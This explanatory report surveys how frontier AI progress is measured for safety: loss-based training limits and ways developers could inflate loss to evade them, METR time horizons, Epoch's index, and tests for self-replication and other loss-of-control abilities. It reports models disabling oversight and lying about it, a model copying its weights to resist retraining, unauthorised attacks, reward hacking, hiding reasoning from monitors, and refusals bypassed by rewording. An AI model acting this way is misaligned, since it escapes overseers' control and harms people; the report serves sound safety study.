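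Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might wait for a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. He thinks loss suits this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number, does not saturate as tests do when models master them, and stays meaningful however much of the research AI has taken over. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own dangers.

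He named four weaknesses himself. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a level of loss does not correspond to any particular danger, the measure leaves out progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is E in the formula above. Without knowing E, one cannot tell whether a fall from 0.73 to 0.70 is a small or a large part of the improvement still possible.

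Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, had a loss of 0.237. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model almost as good, at 0.238, and by November it was using another internally, with a loss of 0.225. Someone who measured only released models would have missed the drop to 0.225, which according to 机器之心 was nearly as large as the drop Anthropic achieved in the whole year from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

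### Progress that the loss does not register

Kaplan's main objection is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it says nothing about what the model learns there. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, a single score estimated from a model's results on many tests. The figures come from 机器之心:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
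|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their index rose from 130 to 140.5.

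In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress could continue under a limit on loss. He used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts a model's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a constant loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into the later stages of training than these developers did.

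A limit on pretraining might slow developers down by leaving them with reinforcement learning, which is less efficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining. But o3's lead over GPT-4o suggests that reinforcement learning can still bring large gains, and developers have far more chips now than when they made o3.

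In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training alone to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. That AI researcher could then build still more capable systems without breaking the limit. The three authors see this objection as a reason to add further limits rather than to reject this one.

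In 2026 the mismatch also appeared in the other direction. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster, but two capability indices did not speed up similarly. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested on 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing out more steps in a longer answer. Improvement in that skill could raise test results while the loss hardly changes, and a model with a much lower loss might gain less from the extra steps. If the researchers are right, there is no fixed relationship between loss and capability, and a limit on loss would correspond to a different level of danger each year.

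### Would a limit push developers towards something riskier?

Kaplan also fears that developers would respond to a limit by applying very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with rewards attached. A mistake in even one reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task, and heavier training strengthens the habit. According to Kaplan, faulty environments contributed to some of the recent incidents with Anthropic's models.

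As evidence that stronger base models are safer, Kaplan gave the results of an automated audit of four models that had gone through later training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, with the smallest base model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, with the largest, at 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it is weak evidence. A comparison of four models from one company cannot separate the effect of the base model from the models' other differences. Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so recognising that it was being tested may have lowered its score more than the others'.

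OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads the chain of thought. It found that the range of tasks its models can do without written reasoning grows as the loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan acknowledges both findings and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to. He answers that the models used as monitors will improve along with pretraining. Better monitors help only if they still have access to evidence of misbehaviour.

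### Making the loss look worse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Under a limit on loss, developers would gain from a base model that predicts badly on the official test and works well everywhere else. For example, a developer could halve the probability the model gives to every real token and assign the rest to nonsense tokens. Since −log₂(p/2) = −log₂ p + 1, the loss would rise by exactly one bit. The developer could later recover the original model by filtering out the nonsense tokens. Larsen and colleagues give the simpler example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because a token with probability zero has infinite surprisal.

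An auditor would spot tricks like these at once, but Kaplan lists subtler ones. A developer could change how the size of the adjustments shrinks near the end of training, add a second training objective, switch to a method that does not predict the next token, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Any of these could raise the measured loss with little effect on the final product, and some have legitimate uses. He notes that worsening the loss costs a company almost nothing, since customers do not pay for low loss. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

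Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to reveal any ability the developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch flagrant cheating, after which companies could amend the standard. They are less confident about unclear cases. For instance, if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at a time, it may be evading the limit or may have found a better method.

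Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the loss of a base model harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company sabotages it on purpose. Zach Stein-Perlman disagrees in a reply, where he argues that a company could surely raise perplexity easily while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Both can be right, because they have different companies in mind. When a developer only wants to track its own research, loss is hard to distort. Its reliability as a binding limit depends on whether someone outside the company has access to the training process.

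### Unused gains that accumulate under a limit

A limit on the loss of finished models does not stop research into better ways of training them. Companies would keep finding improvements, test them on small models and hold them in reserve. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused progress an "overhang". A company or country outside the agreement could get it through theft or a leak, and a company that left the agreement could use it to catch up very quickly.

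If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a company that lifts its limit after one year can train as though it had six times as many chips, and after two years 36 times as many. This is probably an upper estimate, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and nobody could find out which while the limit was in place.

Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves some capacity for faster progress later. If companies agree to use less of their compute to make models more capable, for example, they can later switch it back. This does harm on balance only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the time gained. Companies could also lift a limit in small steps or keep it in place. Suppose a limit holds for a year and a company then makes up the difference in three months. Society has had weaker models than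 it would otherwise have had for most of those 15 months. But a year's progress then arrives in three months, exactly when testers need the most time to examine it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore much prefer a version that also limits research into better pretraining methods.

The limit would also make loss a poor indicator of progress, because the largest models' loss would stay just above the agreed level however much the underlying methods improved. To see how much improvement had accumulated, monitors would need the results of companies' small trial runs, which are closely guarded.

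### Comparing one company with another

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own text and in their own units, so Anthropic's latest internal model does not necessarily predict better than OpenAI's, even though its loss is lower (0.225 compared with 0.732). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan considers only the shapes of the two loss curves comparable.

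Loss per token is hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models both need 300 bits to encode a passage. If one company divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, the losses are 2.3 and 1.7 bits per token, although the models predict the passage equally well. If the rules prohibited losses below 2 bits per token, only the second company would be in breach. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right, since one can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

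The choice of test text also matters. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily assemble a common test set. It would have to keep the text out of every company's training data and replace it regularly, because a model that has already seen a passage predicts it too well. The kind of text may matter less. Ivanov measured the loss of his 19 models on web pages, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice made little difference to his estimate.

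The steep fall in loss on OpenAI's graph in 2026 may partly reflect a change in training data, because recent models train more on code and OpenAI measured loss on code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the fall. Anthropic's curve gives him some support because it also steepened in 2026 on different data, though METR finds the change less clear there.

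### Loss alongside other measures

The two companies agree that developers should track loss but disagree about how much should depend on it. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit on loss even in its current form, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance, although they think other ways of slowing development would work better.

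Kaplan's additions would catch o3, which a limit on loss would miss, but developers can only apply them later. Developers can forecast loss from small trial runs and measure it at the end of pretraining. They can calculate a capability index only once a model can already do what the index measures.

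## Measuring overall capability from test results

After training, testers can directly measure what a model can do, including abilities added by reinforcement learning. Models eventually master any single test, so to track progress over many years, researchers need a scale that outlasts individual tests. METR built one from the time people need for each task, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, built another from the overlap between tests.

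### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, nearly all with results that are checked automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people usually attempt each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks they analysed, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

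The model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success p from the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that bring the curve closest to the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. Because of the logarithm, the step from 1 hour to 2 counts the same as the step from 8 hours to 16.

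Take a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 86% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |

The logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, divided by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 16 hours, or 16 / 2^2.31 ≈ 3.2 hours. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is under five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks.

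METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. METR also notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model does not have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

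### A firm trend through uncertain points

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little more than threefold a year. Growth has been faster since 2024. After METR revised its tasks in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, and a horizon of roughly one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. Faisal took these figures from a report in The Information.

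The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that doubles the length of every task also doubles every horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length, however, would affect the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would really be growing faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

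Horizon estimates can have wide margins of error. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) left out its public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, the estimate dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is very good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them pose.

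METR also found that better performance can produce a lower score. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Unexpected failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much progress they represent. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curved relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth of the horizon.

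### Joining old tests to new ones

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar curve without the human timings. The method, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Many scores may be missing, since few models take every test.

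Suppose an old model and a new one both take a test with a slope of 0.1, and score 18% and 73%. The log odds of these scores are about −1.5 and 1.0. Dividing the difference of 2.5 by 0.1 puts the new model 25 points above the old one. The new model then takes a harder test with the same slope and scores 38%, which is log odds of about −0.5. The harder test is therefore 5 points above the new model and 30 above the old one, even though the old model never took it. A chain of such overlaps puts a 2022 test that every current model has mastered on the same scale as a 2026 test that no early model could attempt.

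The scores determine only the distances between models, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian describe the trade-off between the two methods. Epoch doesn't need human times, so it can combine tests of very different kinds, but an index of 150 doesn't translate into hours or any other everyday unit.

In its analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first at 154 (interval 151.5 to 158.4), with GPT-5.2 at 152 (interval 149 to 157). The intervals overlap, so either model could have been the stronger one. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places.

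### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch used the index to test whether progress had sped up. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. Before that date the record rose by 8.3 points per year, and afterwards it rose by 15.5, which Epoch reports as a 90% acceleration (the two slopes give 85%). The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

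Epoch's 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines did better than a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. But Epoch did not test a curve that steepens gradually, so the evidence for faster progress is better than the evidence for a sudden change in April 2024.

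A more basic objection is that nobody knows whether a point high on the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measuring acceleration requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that AI capability has no such scale. Stretching the upper part of the index would increase the acceleration and compressing it would remove it, without changing how the models rank. However, Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons, beginning in October 2024. METR uses different units, so the index's scale is less likely to have created the effect. But the two series include many of the same models, and both are weighted towards tasks that a computer can mark.

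### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump or a new trend?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was clearly stronger than its predecessors, though it was hard to tell by how much from METR's measurements. Its horizon was at least 16 hours, but METR warned in May that it could not measure reliably above that level with its existing tasks, so a horizon of 20 hours would have been difficult to distinguish from one of 80.

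Anthropic's version of the index did show the jump. It includes some of the company's internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's published report on testing that model, the company's best models had improved by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it.

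Anthropic then estimated how much progress had accelerated, and got very different answers depending on where it placed the break:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Most of the difference arises because the series ends with one unusual model, so the estimate depends mainly on how long before that model the analyst starts the new line. An extra 5.8 points adds about 16 points a year to the slope if the line starts at Opus 4.5, four and a half months earlier, and about 35 if it starts at Opus 4.6, two months earlier. It would add only 5.8 if the line started a full year earlier.

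Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. This was weak evidence that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-off, because Opus 4.7 belonged to a different class of model, did not set a new record, and came too soon to have gained much from the use of Mythos Preview in its development.

Later models made the trend clearer. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic included a graph of the index that also covered some internal models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on LessWrong, redrew the graph with other trend lines. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well, but a jump alone did not. The graph has few models, and the line changes depending on which are included.

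The two explanations imply different lead times. If a threshold is 27.2 points away, reaching it would take two years at the old pace. A single jump of 5.8 points would shorten that to 19 months, a slope 1.63 times as steep would shorten it to 15 months, and both together would shorten it to less than 12. In April 2026, nobody could tell from the index which of these figures to plan for.

### When the tests run out

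In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 to measure more capable systems, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May, Mythos Preview had reached the upper limit of what the expanded set could measure.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. If four people each spend 40 hours on one task, METR must pay for 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the four may fail. METR can ask an expert to estimate the time instead, but these estimates are less accurate than timing one person's attempt. It found that about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. The longest tasks on the list are also likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, since overestimating a task's length moves it up the list.

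These problems make GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week less certain than GPT-5's two-hour horizon was. The tasks that METR added in November are far longer than the old ones, and their lengths are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian add that very long tasks may not follow the same relation between time and difficulty as shorter ones, and that the usual straight-line fit would not reveal the change.

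Saturation is less of a problem for the index because Epoch can keep adding harder tests. But if every model scores zero on a test, Epoch can learn only that the test is hard, so each new test becomes useful only after some model begins to succeed at it.

Another weakness is that METR cannot test every release. Testing one model usually takes it at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, it had not published a horizon for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

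### Test scores and real work

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier decisions. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might do the same work much faster. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used.

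The November revision therefore included work that requires judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch, which gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

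Naam compared benchmarks with company data. Extrapolating from the index, Naam calculated that the best models in September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes, which was based on its own work.

Some of Naam's 133-fold gap may come from the 80% measure itself. Suppose that 15% of real requests fail whatever their length, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the data is missing. To succeed 80% of the time overall, a model then has to complete 94% of the remaining tasks. For the model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon falls from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes, although its ability has not changed. This is only a fivefold drop, so most of the gap needs another explanation, and messy work is the obvious candidate.

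Better scores do bring practical gains. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster using a randomly assigned AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### What a general score leaves out about danger

A general score averages abilities that can be very uneven. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Two models with the same index could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer or hide what they are doing.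 Like any capability test, the index also does not measure propensity.

Even for a single ability, the level of reliability that matters depends on the situation. If one failed attempt would expose an AI system trying to escape supervision, the relevant figure is something like the 99% horizon, which was under five minutes for the model in the example. If the system can try again unnoticed and recognise when it has succeeded, a 20% success rate may be enough, and the same model's 20% horizon is 79 hours. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would succeed at least once 89% of the time. In practice the figure is likely to be lower, because repeated attempts tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

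## Testing for the abilities that loss of control would require

Because a general score can hide large differences in the abilities that would let an AI system undermine human control, testers also examine those abilities separately. Bengio and colleagues list seven that researchers have proposed, without claiming that the list is complete:

| Ability | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Make and carry out plans, delegate, use tools and reach long-term goals despite obstacles |
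| Deception | Systematically give others false beliefs, including about its own aims and actions |
| Theory of mind | Infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself, how people can modify it and where it is running |
| Oversight evasion | Get around monitoring or disable it |
| Persuasion | Convince others to do or believe something |
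| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create or maintain copies or variants of itself |

The definitions refer only to a system's outputs and their effects, so testers can apply them without settling whether an AI system is conscious.

Researchers have seen early forms of several of these abilities in the laboratory. When they gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or was detected. But detection may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

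### Why the combination matters

Most of the seven abilities are useful or fairly harmless on their own. A tutor needs some theory of mind, and a programming agent needs to plan. An AI system that could copy itself but not hide the copies would probably lose them as soon as someone looked. Bengio and colleagues think loss of control would require several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. They judged this to be beyond the systems of early 2026, partly because agents lost track of longer tasks, which has become much less common since.

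A model's chance of completing a whole task can rise much faster than its success rate on the separate steps. Suppose a task has six steps, and the model has the same chance, p, of completing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all six is p⁶, which is 26% at p = 0.8 and 74% at p = 0.95. A rise of 15 percentage points on each step therefore almost triples the chance of completing the whole task.

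The average can also hide a single weak step. If a model succeeds 95% of the time at five steps and 5% of the time at the sixth, its average is again 80%, but it completes the whole sequence only 4% of the time. If a new version raises success on the weak step to 95%, it completes the sequence 74% of the time.

Real systems don't follow this formula exactly, because they may be able to repeat a failed step or find a way around it.

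### Mapping which abilities depend on which

If all further progress depends on one weak step, that step is worth watching. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for finding such steps in advance. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event of concern, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. They then identify the milestones that would make many others possible, and the bottlenecks that block the way to an important later milestone. Progress on either kind is an early warning.

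To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, using interviews in which 25 experts had described what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They found three candidates. The first was flexible memory, and the second was the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as intentions. The third was the ability to represent an input as separate parts, which they thought underlay grammar, mathematical reasoning and forming concepts.

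That third candidate has not worked well as a warning. Language models have since become good at grammar and mathematics, but it is hard to say whether or when they acquired such representations. A bottleneck is useful for monitoring only if someone can test whether a model has passed it.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that any such map would be uncertain and need revision, and that a wrong one could direct attention to the wrong research. A good one might speed up AI development by showing researchers which problems to solve first. The method also assumes some delay between a canary and the advances it makes possible. They still preferred an imperfect map to none, and suggested a low bar for calling something a canary, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. They expected more reliable results for narrow, well-defined events. Self-replication is a good example, because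 its main steps are fairly clear.

### Self-replication, from threat model to score

A test of a dangerous ability starts from a threat model, which describes how the harm would happen. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights, its code and the software it needs to run. If the copies can make further copies, people can no longer stop the system by switching off one machine.

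AISI's test, RepliBench, divides this into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there and keeping it running. Each part consists of simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing a financial service's identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine.

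*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that RepliBench scores these parts separately. It also cites a result that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups when it had ten attempts at each task. If the attempts were independent, a 7% chance of success on each attempt would be enough to score above 50%.

In May 2026, the same researchers, from Palisade Research, published a test of the whole sequence. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, copy a model and its software onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

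| Model | Release | Complete successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% is too large to be due to chance, even with such small samples. The improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 broke into the target in every run but copied the weights in only 22% of them. Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 86% of runs but then usually failed to get the copy to respond. Opus 4.6 could do both. A test of hacking alone would have shown no progress between May 2025 and February 2026, because Opus 4 already had a perfect score.

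The test was much easier than real self-replication. Each target had a single known type of flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which computer to attack. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download, rather than themselves, because their developers keep their weights on company servers. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips.

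Downloadable models don't have to steal their own weights to copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread without human help from one rented machine to three others on three continents before the researchers ended the experiment. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reported in June that another AI-driven program had spread by itself through an isolated test network.

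These results also show that a dependency map can mislead people into treating a step as a bottleneck when another route avoids it. In February, Bengio and colleagues had named identity checks at cloud companies as a step that models could not reliably pass. The agents in the Palisade experiment did not have to pass one, because they took over a computer instead of renting it.

### Thresholds for self-replication

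The last step is to decide what score should trigger a response. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication. In 2024 the company changed this threshold to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to those it researches, so a high score no longer delays a release. Both companies had weakened or dropped their commitments on replication by the time models became good at the full sequence.

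Choosing where to set the threshold is difficult. AISI notes that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being asked. This is a good reason not to ban a model based on its score. A threshold could still be useful, because a high score could require the developer to run a harder test, such as one with defended targets.

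### What a model can do and what it tends to do

GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 attempts in the Palisade experiment. Its success rate was 33% excluding refusals and 15% counting them as failures. The 33% figure better measures its capability. The refusals are evidence about its propensity, but this evidence is fragile because Air and colleagues could sometimes get around refusals by describing the task differently.

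In a capability test, testers tell the model to do a dangerous task and help it perform as well as it can. If the model succeeds, it can do the task under those conditions, but if it fails, the testers may simply not have helped it enough.

A propensity test gives the model an opportunity to do something dangerous, and perhaps a motive, but doesn't instruct it to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, for example, includes a scenario in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the services an agent looks after. An agent that copies itself unprompted in such a test has shown that it will do so in at least one kind of situation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model might act differently in other situations or may have recognised the test. "Passing" a propensity test means not doing the dangerous thing, whereas passing a capability test means doing it.

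Propensity can vary greatly with the situation. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. A tester who ran only the comparison would have concluded that the behaviour was rare.

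Ruling out a rare behaviour also takes many trials. If testers see no cases in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 test transcripts for models reasoning about doing badly on purpose, and found no cases. Even if the monitor missed nothing, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 900, or about 1,100 cases in a million conversations.

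Propensity tests sometimes give a clear warning. In September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* described a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which the model, with its protective filters turned off, carried out attacks that nobody had authorised. It did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Capability tests can also reveal propensity by accident. In July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise.

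### Combining the results in one score

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) tries to combine the two kinds of evidence. It uses the criminological idea that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act and weak control. The researchers divided these three factors into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 tasks.

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
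| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, cyberattack skills, abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
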